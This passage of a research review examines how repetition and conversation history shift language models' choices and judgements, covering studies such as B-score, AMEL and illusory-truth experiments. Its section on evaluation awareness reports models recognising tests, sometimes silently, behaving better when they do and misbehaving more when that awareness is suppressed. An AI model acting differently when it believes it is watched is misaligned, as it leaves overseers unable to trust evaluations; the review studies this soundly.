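The correction weakened the pattern for the two positive questions without removing it, and slightly strengthened it for the negative one. Positive meaning is least able to explain the result for "worst", since a pleasant word is a poor answer to that question. Christian and colleagues compare the pattern to the mere exposure effect and suggest that it comes from the language models that developers turn into reward models.

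*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) indirectly supports that explanation. Christian and colleagues had found that one developer's reward model based on Llama favoured "freedom", while another based on Gemma favoured "love". The 2026 paper found the same contrast between the Llama and Gemma language models themselves. This supports the view that reward models inherit such preferences from the underlying model, but it does not show that frequency caused the difference.

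Christian and colleagues also did not vary how often a word appeared in training. Common words may score higher for other reasons, such as rare words making odd answers. Zajonc had also found that people view common words more favourably, as *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) recounts, but he used nonsense words to vary exposure directly. A similar experiment could train reward models on invented words that appear at different frequencies.

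### Contamination, recognition and habituation

Earlier exposure can also help a model answer a test question or recognise that it is being tested. Both effects differ from habituation, and each should produce a different pattern of behaviour.

Contamination means that test items or their answers have leaked into the training data or into material the model can look up. It can change the model's answer to a leaked item the first time the item appears in the test, but it should not affect a newly written item of the same kind. Anthropic used a related check on Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had solved 11 web-search problems in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the problems, the model still solved eight. If an answer has leaked into the weights, researchers cannot remove it this way and have to write new problems.

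Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change its behaviour on any item that looks like part of a test, even one it has never seen. Habituation would instead produce a normal response at first, a weaker response as the item recurs in the same context, and a strong response when a different item appears.

When a model's response declines over forty nearly identical questions, it can be hard to tell whether the model has habituated or has recognized a test, because the repetition is itself a sign of a test. A new item in the same format should restore the response if the model has habituated, but not if recognition caused the decline. Changing the format too would not separate the two explanations, because the new format might make the conversation look less like a test and so restore the response in either case.

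Recognition may change a response without weakening it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this 2025 model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed patterns related to this awareness in the model's internal activity, it remarked on being tested less often and sometimes misbehaved more. In a preference test, recognition might similarly push a model towards the option that seems more respectable.

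A model can recognise an artificial-looking item as a test even in a fresh context. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the set contained many variants of only three scenarios, and the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Recent system cards suggest that such remarks have become more common, though not with every release. Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but the rate for Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 then voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also saw more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

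Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always state its recognition, so counting remarks misses some cases. The company also examined internal activity in Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified 43% of that model's audit transcripts as containing a concrete choice shaped by awareness of a test, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company does not estimate how much behaviour changed or in which direction.

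The size of that change matters more to a preference test than the number of remarks, and the two may be only loosely related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts comments about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario", and its scoring instructions favour flagging doubtful cases, so its rates will be higher than stricter instructions would produce. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use. They found that the highest-ranked models could change depending on which model generated the ordinary transcripts.

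### The person or model doing the judging

A judge can see an item repeatedly even when the tested model sees it only once. If a judge model scores many pairs in a single conversation, the earlier pairs remain in its context. Scoring each pair in a fresh context avoids this. Human judges cannot clear their memory between pairs, and even exposure they do not remember can sway them, as it did in the octagon experiment.

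Some tests add a model that writes the questions. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, an investigator model probed the tested model and could restart the conversation dozens of times. The tested model started fresh each time, so it could not habituate across restarts. However, the trials were not independent, because the investigator could use earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

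A judge's training may also affect its verdicts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This is evidence that the label affected its grades. To test whether familiarity itself raises grades, a researcher would have to compare grades for familiar and unfamiliar texts without telling the judge who wrote them.

| Route | What persists | Does a reset remove it? | How to detect it |
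|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls in fresh contexts | Nothing, if the weights are fixed and no memory is added | No reset needed | Save full prompts, settings and the name of the model that answered; repeat a fixed prompt at intervals |
| One conversation | Earlier questions and answers, or a summary of them | Yes, a new conversation does, unless there is a separate memory | Search each saved prompt for the item; compare with a fresh context |
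| Notes or memory between sessions | Files, database entries and past chats | Only if the reset also clears the memory and restores the files | Inspect stored material before and after each trial; repeat with memory off |
| Training | What the weights have learned | No | Compare old items with newly written ones; check for word-frequency effects; score transcripts for signs of test recognition |
| Judge or question-writer | A model's context and training, or a person's memory | A new context clears a model's history but not its training; a person's memory remains | Record what each judge has seen; have a new judge score a sample |

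## What happens when the same question or statement is repeated in a conversation

A researcher can test whether conversation history changes a model's choices by asking one question many times in fresh contexts, asking it the same number of times in a single conversation, and comparing the answers.

### Thirty separate calls and thirty turns

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, made this comparison with eight models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Command R and R+, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They sent each question 30 times in separate calls, then asked it 30 times in a row in one conversation, and ran the whole procedure ten times. They kept the wording the same from turn to turn but shuffled any listed options each time, so that position bias could not keep favoring the same option.

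The 36 questions covered nine topics, such as digits, countries, football clubs and politics. Each topic had four questions, which asked for a preference, a random choice, an easy fact and a hard fact. The table shows the four digit questions as examples, with average results for each question type.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-4o's top answer, separate calls | Same answer, one conversation | Average B-score, eight models |
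|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which digit between 0 and 9 do you prefer? | 89% | 68% | +0.27 |
| Random choice | Generate a random digit between 0 and 9. | 77% | 29% | +0.41 |
| Hard fact | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% | +0.15 |
| Easy fact | Which digit is the only even prime number? | Almost always correct | Almost always correct | +0.06 |

The B-score in the last column measures how much an answer loses when the model can see its earlier answers:

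B-score of an answer = its share in separate calls − its share in one conversation.

When asked for a random digit in separate calls, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time. When the question was repeated within one conversation, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. The B-score is the first rate minus the second, so 7 scores 0.70 − 0.10, or +0.60. When asked to vote for Trump or Biden in a virtual election, GPT-4o consistently chose Biden in both settings, which gives a B-score of 0. For factual questions, Vo and colleagues scored the top answer only when it was wrong, because a model that always gives the correct answer is not biased.

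The digits are spread evenly in a conversation because the next answer can depend on which digits are still missing, whereas each separate call starts from the same lopsided probabilities. Vo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for 100 evenly distributed digits in a single reply, and it produced each digit about equally often, so it can evidently balance a list that it can read. Raising the temperature had a weaker effect. In separate calls, GPT-4o chose 7 every time at temperature 0 and still about 40% of the time at 1.5.

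An even spread is not necessarily random, though. A model that went through the digits in order would also give each one 10% of the time, so average shares cannot distinguish it from a random chooser. But it would never give the same digit twice in a row, whereas a random chooser would do so on about one turn in ten.

The same shift appeared on BBQ, an established set of questions about social stereotypes. Vo and colleagues used questions that gave too little information to choose between the two people described, and removed the "unknown" option. Across four models, the more common choice fell from 94% of answers in separate calls to 77% in a conversation.

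The average B-score over all questions and models hardly changed when Vo and colleagues used 10 calls and 10 turns instead of 30 of each. A score for a single question is much less certain. If the true share of an answer is 70%, an estimate from 30 separate calls has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and one from 10 calls has a standard error of 14 points. The estimate from the conversation also has an error, which is harder to calculate because the turns are not independent.

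### Does a choice that survives repetition show a preference?

If a model's favourite answer to a preference question survives repetition, so that its B-score is near zero, Vo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model really prefers it. If the answer fades, they attribute it to a bias that the model corrects once it can read its own answers. On average, favourite answers faded less on preference questions than on random ones, which fits this account. In Command R+, however, they faded more on preference questions (+0.35) than on random ones (+0.29).

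The wording of the questions could also explain the averages. Someone who asks a model for a random digit thirty times in a row is asking for a random series, and a series with 21 sevens would be a poor one. Asking thirty times which digit the model prefers gives it no such reason to vary its answers. A model that followed each instruction would show the pattern that Vo and colleagues found, whether or not it had a preference.

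Some questions in the preference group do not ask for a preference. One asks for a sentence about the chief executive of a tech company and offers four racial groups to choose from. In separate calls, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept describing an Asian executive. Within a single conversation, it described an Asian executive first, an African one on the second turn and a Caucasian one later. A human writer given the same request repeatedly would probably vary the sentences too. Another question asks for a name for a son, and a parent who asks that again probably wants a different name.

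A repeated question can also suggest that the first answer was wrong. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) lists messages from impatient users who repeat a question, in every case because the earlier answers failed. Some experiments challenge the answer explicitly, with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" (*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, 2025). Vo and colleagues kept the wording identical to avoid such hints, but repetition alone may still suggest that the answer was wrong.

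The results for hard facts are consistent with this. How often GPT-4o gave its top answer to those questions fell from 68% to 39%, even though they have fixed answers, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi. Vo and colleagues compare the change to step-by-step reasoning, in which a model reconsiders its first answer. In one of their examples, a model first names Biden as the 47th president and eventually switches to the correct answer, Trump. But the question offered only two names, so a model that abandoned the wrong one for any reason would have ended up with the right one.

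A deeper problem is that real preferences fade too. Lloyd and colleagues' rats poked less and less for a lamp they had at first worked for. A person who likes chocolate ice cream best may ask for vanilla after three bowls of chocolate. By the reasoning behind the B-score, that switch would be evidence that the preference for chocolate was only a bias.

A choice can also persist across repetitions without being a preference, because text already in the context can make a model more likely to produce the same text again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in small models that work as agents. When the transcript showed that a tool call had failed, the models became more likely to make the identical call again. Compared with one failure, two identical failures multiplied the probability of the call by about 28, and three multiplied it by about 56 (increases of 3.33 and 4.03 on a natural-log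 scale). Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. A preference for the call seems an unlikely explanation, since it kept failing.

Copying of this kind can push a B-score below zero. Suppose a model chooses A in 80% of separate calls and then sticks to A in every turn of a conversation. Its B-score for A is 0.8 − 1.0, or −0.2, which Vo and colleagues would interpret as a bias against A. Their own results include an average B-score of −0.12 on easy questions that Llama 3.1 405B most often got wrong in separate calls, which means the wrong answers became more common in conversation.

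The other half of the distinction is also doubtful, because a lopsided answer to a question that asks for a random choice may reflect a preference. In an experiment in *Value Leakage*, models had to choose activities at random. They favoured the options they preferred and rarely disclosed this. They usually described the choice as random, or as a language model's best attempt at randomness.

Vo and colleagues tested the B-score as an aid in deciding whether to accept a model's answer. Adding the score to other signals made those decisions more accurate by 9.3 percentage points on their own questions. That test left out the preference questions, which have no correct answer, so it does not support the claim about preferences. The B-score is better understood as a measure of the total effect of a conversation on an answer. A large positive or negative score means that choices made in one conversation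 will differ from choices made in fresh contexts. To learn why they differ, a tester has to change something else, such as the wording of the request.

### Evidence from later models

The models that Vo and colleagues tested date from 2024. More recent studies cover parts of their design.

Later models still tend to answer 7. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. When the models had to pick a number from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. In all 15 usable comparisons of a model before and after this further training, the later version chose less evenly, so the training seems to strengthen such habits. The paper also cites a study of 11 models by Zhao and colleagues, which found that asking for many random numbers in one batch gives different results from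 asking for them in independent calls.

The results are very different when repeated queries share no history. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly sent the same queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and measured how similar the lists in the answers were. Nearly all the ChatGPT answers were labeled GPT-5.5. If earlier queries had gradually changed the responses, answers close together in time should have been more alike than answers further apart. However, the correlation between similarity and the time between answers was close to zero for all three products, ranging from −0.002 to +0.009. The wording still varied a great deal. Even for Gemini, which repeated itself most often, fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand had the same text.

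Most repeats of a query came within a few minutes, so this result provides little evidence about changes over weeks or months. It does support using fresh contexts within a single test session.

### Repeated statements in a simulated news feed

A researcher can also repeat a statement, rather than a question, and then ask the model to rate it. In people, this procedure produces the illusory truth effect, in which a claim seems truer after repetition. Hasher and colleagues reported the effect in 1977, after students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The students gave higher truth ratings to repeated statements, whether these were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

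Griffin and colleagues (2023) adapted the experiment for text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. Repetition raised the model's ratings of truth but had no significant effect on its ratings of interest, importance or sentiment. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) builds on this study by testing whether newer models behave the same way when they play social media users. This matters for simulations of how misinformation spreads, because the simulated users should be about as susceptible to repetition as real ones.

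In each trial of their experiment, the model first scrolled through five feeds of four posts each and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. Then, in the same context, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. It rated them on only one quality per trial, which was truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

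Bouleimen and colleagues used 100 statements that Griffin and colleagues had written and never put online. They placed each statement in ten different sets of feeds and ran each set three times. Four models, three of them run at two temperatures, produced 336,000 ratings in total. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Interpretation by Bouleimen and colleagues |
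|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 | Illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 | Mere exposure effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | Small illusory truth effect, reversed exposure effect |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 | No effect on truth |

Bouleimen and colleagues call the result an illusory truth effect if repetition raises truth ratings more than any others, and mere exposure if it raises all the ratings and truth does not stand out. Gemma and Qwen differ less than these labels suggest. Gemma also rated repeated statements well over half a point higher for importance and sentiment, whereas Griffin and colleagues had found no significant change in either. In Qwen, importance ratings rose only 0.17 points more than truth ratings.

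The size of the effect also depended on how a statement fared without repetition. For each model, Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the line

repeated rating = new rating + offset + (new rating − 4) × tilt.

For Gemma's truth ratings at temperature 1, the offset was 0.87 and the tilt was −0.37. A statement that Gemma rated 2 when it was new would rise to about 3.6 after repetition, one rated 4 would rise to about 4.9, and one rated 6 would rise to about 6.1. In a preference test, this effect would narrow the gap between strong and weak options if both were repeated equally often. If only the weak option were repeated, it could overtake a moderately stronger one.

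GPT-5 nano's lower ratings for interest look most like habituation, which Bouleimen and colleagues mention as one possible explanation, along with scepticism. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the model to play a person scrolling through a feed, and most people would find a post less interesting the sixth time. To identify habituation itself, a researcher would need at least a test of specificity or dishabituation.

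The experiment also does not show whether repetition has more effect than a single earlier appearance, because it compares statements the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen. The 15 other posts in the feeds each appeared once and would have allowed that comparison, but the model did not rate them afterwards. The model could also comment on the repeated statement or share it, so a higher truth rating might come partly from consistency with its own earlier comments, as with the repeated answers in the B-score experiment.

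Statistical significance is weaker evidence here than usual, because the three runs of each set of feeds gave practically identical ratings, even at the higher temperature. If the analysis counted them as three independent observations, its test statistics could be too large by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. The large effects in Gemma and Qwen would still be clearly significant after correcting for this. Llama's small rise in truth ratings would be borderline, and GPT-5 nano's slight fall in sentiment ratings would no longer be significant.

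Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 24.3% for differences between statements and 25.3% for differences between the surrounding feeds. A tester who varied the repeated item but always used the same surrounding text could easily mistake an effect of that text for an effect of repetition. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3.1 answered some identical questions differently depending on the preceding conversation.

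### One assertion repeated a thousand times

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a question followed by up to 1,000 copies of the same assertion. One question was how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a United States senator before he died, and the assertion was that "Five" is true. The prompt contained no argument for the assertion and no earlier answer from the model, so only the number of copies changed.

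Some answers changed almost immediately, and others changed only after many copies of the assertion. In other cases, the assertion had some influence at first but further copies added none, or the answer never changed.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model treats every copy as fresh evidence. If it began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against "five" and each copy doubled the odds in favour, ten copies would be enough to change the answer, and a thousand would change any answer.

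Hu and colleagues prove that as a text is repeated more times, the model's internal state at the point where it answers approaches a limit. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a common way of encoding token positions. The state approaches a limit because attention weights add up to 1, which caps the copies' combined weight, and because each copy contributes much the same content as the last. Whether the answer changes depends on which side of the boundary between answers the limit falls.

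A formula with invented numbers shows how the same process can produce different outcomes. Let N be the number of copies and s the strength of the assertion, and let the lead of the asserted answer over the original one be

lead = −3 + s × N / (N + 10).

The model changes its answer when the lead becomes positive. If s is 40, one copy of the assertion is enough. If s is 5, the answer changes at the sixteenth copy. If s is 2, the lead never rises above −1, however often the assertion appears, so the answer never changes. A researcher who stopped at ten copies would see no change in either of the last two cases and could not tell them apart.

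The experiments broadly support the theory. At 1,000 copies, the models' probabilities for the next token had largely stopped changing. Hu and colleagues estimated the limit for each question and used it to predict whether the answer would change. Averaged over the six models, the predictions were right in 80% to 86% of cases, depending on whether the original and asserted answers were correct. However, the researchers calculated each limit from the internal state of a model that had already processed hundreds of copies. The success rate is therefore good evidence for their account of the mechanism, but it does not show that a tester could predict the effect of many repetitions from the effect of a few.

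An assertion also differs from a picture or task repeated in a preference test, because it includes an answer for the model to give. The levelling-off may still be general, since *AMEL* (2026) found it with histories made of different items, where five turns shifted a model's judgements about as much as fifty. If so, a tester cannot calculate the total effect of repetition by multiplying the effect of one repetition by the number of repetitions in the test.

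### When the prompt says that repetition lowers value

A model can also give repeated material a lower score because of instructions in its prompt. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) simulated interviews about controversial topics. At each step, a model scored several views that the simulated person might hold, and the software selected the highest-scoring one. Each score was the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the view provided valuable information about the person. Whether the simulated person then confirmed the selected view was random, and the result became part of the history. To isolate the effect of that history, De Lima and Yang had the model score the same views with and without it.

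Some of the new views closely resembled one that the person had already confirmed. Qwen2.5 14B gave them an average score of 0.82 without the history and 0.26 with it. The drop could reflect a preference against familiar material, but it could also come from a sentence in the prompt: "Repeated information makes it less valuable." De Lima and Yang then removed that sentence and measured the scores again.

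| Model | With the sentence: no history → history | Without the sentence: no history → history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 → 0.26 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.95 |

Without the prompt's sentence saying that repetition lowers value, the fall in scores almost disappeared in Qwen2.5 14B and became a slight rise in the two larger Mistral models. The models could read about similar views in both versions of the test, so if that had been enough to weaken their response, as in habituation, the scores should have fallen in both. The fall therefore came from the models following an instruction.

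With the sentence in place, Qwen2.5 14B also gave an average of 0.26 to views that resembled a confirmed one, but 0.65 to views that resembled only unconfirmed ones. The instruction gives a reason for this gap, since asking again about a view the person has already confirmed adds little, whereas an unconfirmed view leaves more to find out. Habituation does not, because the history contained similar material in both cases.

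The two smallest models in the table did not lower their scores even with the sentence. To follow it, a model has to recognise that a differently worded view repeats an earlier one and then apply the rule. The smaller models may have failed at either step, so their steady scores are not evidence that they valued the repeated views more.

The instruction also changed what the software later selected. When Qwen2.5 14B did the scoring, the software selected 21% of the candidate views that resembled a confirmed one if the prompt included the sentence but not the history, and 4% if it included the history. Someone who saw the selections but not the prompt could easily have described this as a preference for novelty.

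Removing one sentence was a simple and effective control, and a similar change to the prompt would help with the B-score. A researcher could tell the model that a repeated question is not a request for a different answer, then run the thirty turns again. If the favourite answer no longer became less frequent, the original decline probably came from how the model interpreted the repetition. If the decline continued, that explanation would be less likely, but the result would not show whether the favourite had been a preference.

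### Which way repetition pushes

Repetition can raise or lower a response, so a tester cannot correct for it by assuming that it always lowers one. In the news-feed experiment, the same five appearances raised Qwen's ratings of interest by half a point and lowered GPT-5 nano's by a quarter of a point. The effect also depends on the question. Thirty turns left GPT-4o's answers to easy factual questions almost unchanged but removed most of its favouritism in random choices.

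The direction of the effect can vary between similar questions, even for one model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about medical decisions to 19 model configurations, in one conversation and in separate calls. When the models had to decide which of two patients should receive care, they left the choice to chance 83% of the time in a conversation and 64% of the time in separate calls. On other questions, some models gave higher ratings in separate calls and others gave lower ones, and no model moved consistently in one direction. The conversations contained several different questions, so repetition was not the only influence.

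Correcting for repetition in the wrong direction would increase the error. Suppose Qwen would rate two statements as equally interesting when new, but a tester shows one of them five times before asking for ratings. Based on the figures above, the repeated statement would score about 0.5 points higher. A tester who expected habituation and added half a point to the repeated statement's rating to compensate would double the false preference to about one point.

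## What happens when many different items are judged in one conversation

A judge model usually works through a list of different items, such as fifty customer comments to approve or reject. Developers often put the whole list in one conversation because it is cheaper. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each comment 200, fifty separate calls process 110,000 tokens, not counting the answers. One conversation adds 12,000 tokens of new text, and the provider can reuse its saved results for text it has already processed. The saving shrinks if the provider also reuses its results for the instructions across separate calls.

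No comment appears twice in such a batch, so there is no exposure effect in the strict sense. There can still be carry-over, where one trial influences a later one, whether or not the item is the same. The model might repeat its earlier answers. It might respond to the mix of verdicts, for instance by becoming more lenient after a long run of rejections. Or it might judge differently because the conversation already contains judgements, whatever the verdicts were.

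### Verdicts that change with the history

The largest experiment on this question is *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), in which Temkit tested 12 models in 84,088 calls. The models judged 63 items using three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Most of the models judged every item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each of 12 kinds of history. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgements of other items, and the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly balanced. Temkit supplied these verdicts and made them accurate, so the models were not reacting to obvious mistakes.

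The majority verdict after a history differed from the majority verdict in a fresh context in 15.3% of 8,387 comparisons, each covering one model, one item, and one kind and length of history. The two verdicts differed in 29% of comparisons for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals.

Chance can explain only part of this. In 88% of the comparisons that Temkit sorted by uncertainty, the model had given the same answer in every fresh call, and random sampling would rarely reverse an answer that consistent. Even if chance reversed half of the other 12%, it would explain only 6 percentage points.

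For each comparison, Temkit also measured the change in how often the model gave a particular answer. The average change, in either direction, was 13.5 percentage points for the items on which a model's fresh calls were most divided and 4.1 points for those on which they were unanimous. This is plausible, since a small influence can change a close decision but not a clear one. In a preference test, repeated exposure would most affect choices between options that the model finds about equally attractive.

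The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift in either direction. That is weaker evidence, because answers to uncertain items vary more by chance. If a model says "yes" to an item half the time, two sets of ten calls will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed.

Longer histories did not produce larger shifts (the correlation between length and score was −0.001). But the shortest history had five judgements, so the experiment cannot show whether one or two would have been enough to cause a shift. History length may also matter for some models. In a follow-up on code, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of answering "yes" was 4 points higher after 50 turns than after five when the history was mostly "no", and 13 points higher when it was mostly "yes".

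### Towards "yes" or towards "no"?

*AMEL* describes the overall shift as a push towards "no", but its own formula implies the opposite. After a mostly-"no" or balanced history, the formula is

score = share of "no" answers after the history − share of "no" answers in a fresh context.

A negative score therefore means the model said "no" less often. After a mostly-"yes" history, the formula counts "yes" answers instead. The table compares what the formula implies with how the paper describes the results.

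| History | Average score | Meaning according to the formula | Meaning according to the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "No" falls by 11.3 points | Shift towards "no" |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "No" falls by 10.1 points | Shift towards "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" rises by 5.3 points | Shift towards "yes" |

Other results in the paper support the formula. In the follow-up on code, Temkit read the probability of "yes" directly from GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. The probability started at 13% and 14%, respectively, and rose after every history tested, including the mostly-"no" ones. The paper also lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten fresh calls and accepted in all ten calls after a mostly-"no" history, and each has a score of −1, as the formula requires.

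If the formula is right throughout, all three kinds of history made "yes" more common, by an average of 8.9 points. The paper's overall average of −5.4 points would then understate the size of the effect, because it counts a rise in "yes" as negative for two kinds of history and positive for the third.

However, the follow-up covered only two small models and one type of item, and it included no balanced histories. The five comments are also extreme cases. The direction of the shift across the 12 models therefore remains unclear. The public dataset lists the history and the answer for each call, so counting the "yes" answers would show the direction. The share of changed verdicts is the same whichever direction the count shows.

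### The mix of verdicts or the act of judging

On either reading, balanced histories moved the answers by about 10 points. Copying cannot easily explain that, because a balanced history contains as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. A longer prompt might change the answers by itself, so Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual questions and their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" On the code items, the average score changed as follows.

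| Model | After 50 balanced judgements | After 50 factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

Most of the shift therefore came from the earlier judgements rather than from the length of the conversation, at least in these two models.

The same comparison casts doubt on another of Temkit's conclusions, that five mostly-"no" turns are enough wherever they appear. Temkit placed five such turns among 45 balanced ones, and the average scores were −0.36 with the five at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread throughout. But balanced histories alone gave an average of about −0.38 for the same two models and the same code items, so the five turns may have added nothing. A simpler interpretation is that the scores were affected by having a history of judging, and hardly at all by the mix of verdicts.

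Mostly-"no" histories produced larger shifts than mostly-"yes" ones (17 points against 11, ignoring direction). Models may have been responding to the word "no" or to the rejection it expresses. To test this, Temkit changed the question about code to "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. Mostly-"no" histories should still have the larger effect if the word is responsible, but mostly-"yes" histories should if the rejection is. With only 21 items for each of two models, the differences were too small to support either explanation.

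In most of these experiments, the history contained verdicts that Temkit had chosen. Three models also judged 21 items in a row with their own answers as the history. When the acceptable items came first and the unacceptable ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. But a model that saw each item alone would also reject the unacceptable ones, so the rise does not show that the models were copying their earlier answers.

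### Models that imitate their own replies

Studies of agents give better evidence of copying. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined where a model's attention goes as it writes a reply. At the tenth token of a new reply, for example, much of the attention goes to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. Looking up information would not by itself explain this focus on matching positions, so the pattern suggests that the model uses its earlier replies as templates. Wan and colleagues call this conversational inertia.

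They also measured how well agents performed on eight simulated tasks, including mazes and online shopping, with different amounts of history. One method kept everything, and another kept only the last six rounds. A third let the history grow to 12 rounds, cut it back to the latest round, and repeated. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | History cut periodically |
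|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Cutting the history removes the model's earlier replies, but it also removes the feedback from the environment and shortens the prompt, so the higher scores do not prove that copying caused the poor performance. GPT-4o mini also scored higher with the full history on two of the eight tasks, so less history was not always better. But attention to earlier replies grew as the conversation lengthened, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable, as Wan and colleagues would expect if the replies were the problem.

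Models can also stick to earlier reasoning after receiving new or corrected information. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems one piece at a time, or with wrong figures that they later corrected. They used GPT-4o to trace the cause of each wrong final answer, and it attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies. They included only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information in one prompt, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the failures.

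Chen and colleagues found that the final reply resembled the previous one about equally often in conversations that ended well and in those that ended badly. They conclude that models stick to their previous reasoning regardless of its quality. The evidence for this comes mainly from the failed conversations, since a good earlier reply in a successful one was worth keeping. However, GPT-4o both rated the resemblance and identified the causes of the errors, so these results depend on its judgement.

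Training can weaken this tendency. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for final replies that would also have been likely if all the information had come in one prompt. After this training, the resemblance fell in conversations that had gone badly and stayed high in those that had gone well. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems presented in pieces rose from 64% to 86%, though a standard training method that rewarded only correct answers had already raised it to 80%.

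### When similar questions look like carry-over

In both of these studies, the model continues working on one task. *Old Habits Die Hard* is closer to a batch of separate items. It examined whether a refusal, a false answer or a case of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) makes the same behaviour more likely on the next question. For each behaviour, it calculated

persistence = chance that the behaviour follows itself + chance that its absence follows its absence.

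The score adds the chance that a model repeats one type of reply to the chance that it repeats the other. If the previous reply makes no difference, the score is 1. Across three open models and six datasets, the average was 1.31. Persistence was strongest for refusals. On one dataset, the models refused 90% of the questions that followed a refusal and 33% of those that followed an ordinary answer. They therefore answered 67% of the questions in the second group, which gives a score of 0.90 + 0.67, or 1.57.

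These scores overstate carry-over because the researchers had grouped similar questions together. Suppose a model with no memory receives ten dangerous requests and refuses them all, then receives ten harmless ones and answers them all. Nine of the ten refusals are followed by another refusal, and every answer except the last, which has nothing after it, is followed by another answer. Persistence is 0.9 + 1, or 1.9, even though no reply influenced any other.

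Persistence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions. They took this to mean that the model's history stops affecting it when the topic changes, but shuffling would also lower the score of the model with no memory.

The paper's test of identical questions after different conversations avoids most of this problem. On this test, the reported chances for Llama 3.1 8B add up to an average of 1.10 across the six datasets, with 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal datasets. Some carry-over remains, but much less than the main results suggest, and refusals no longer stand out. *Old Habits Die Hard* also reports scores from 0.99 to 1.40 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but these come from the sorted questions, so they are poor evidence of carry-over in larger models.

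### Seeing one's own first choice

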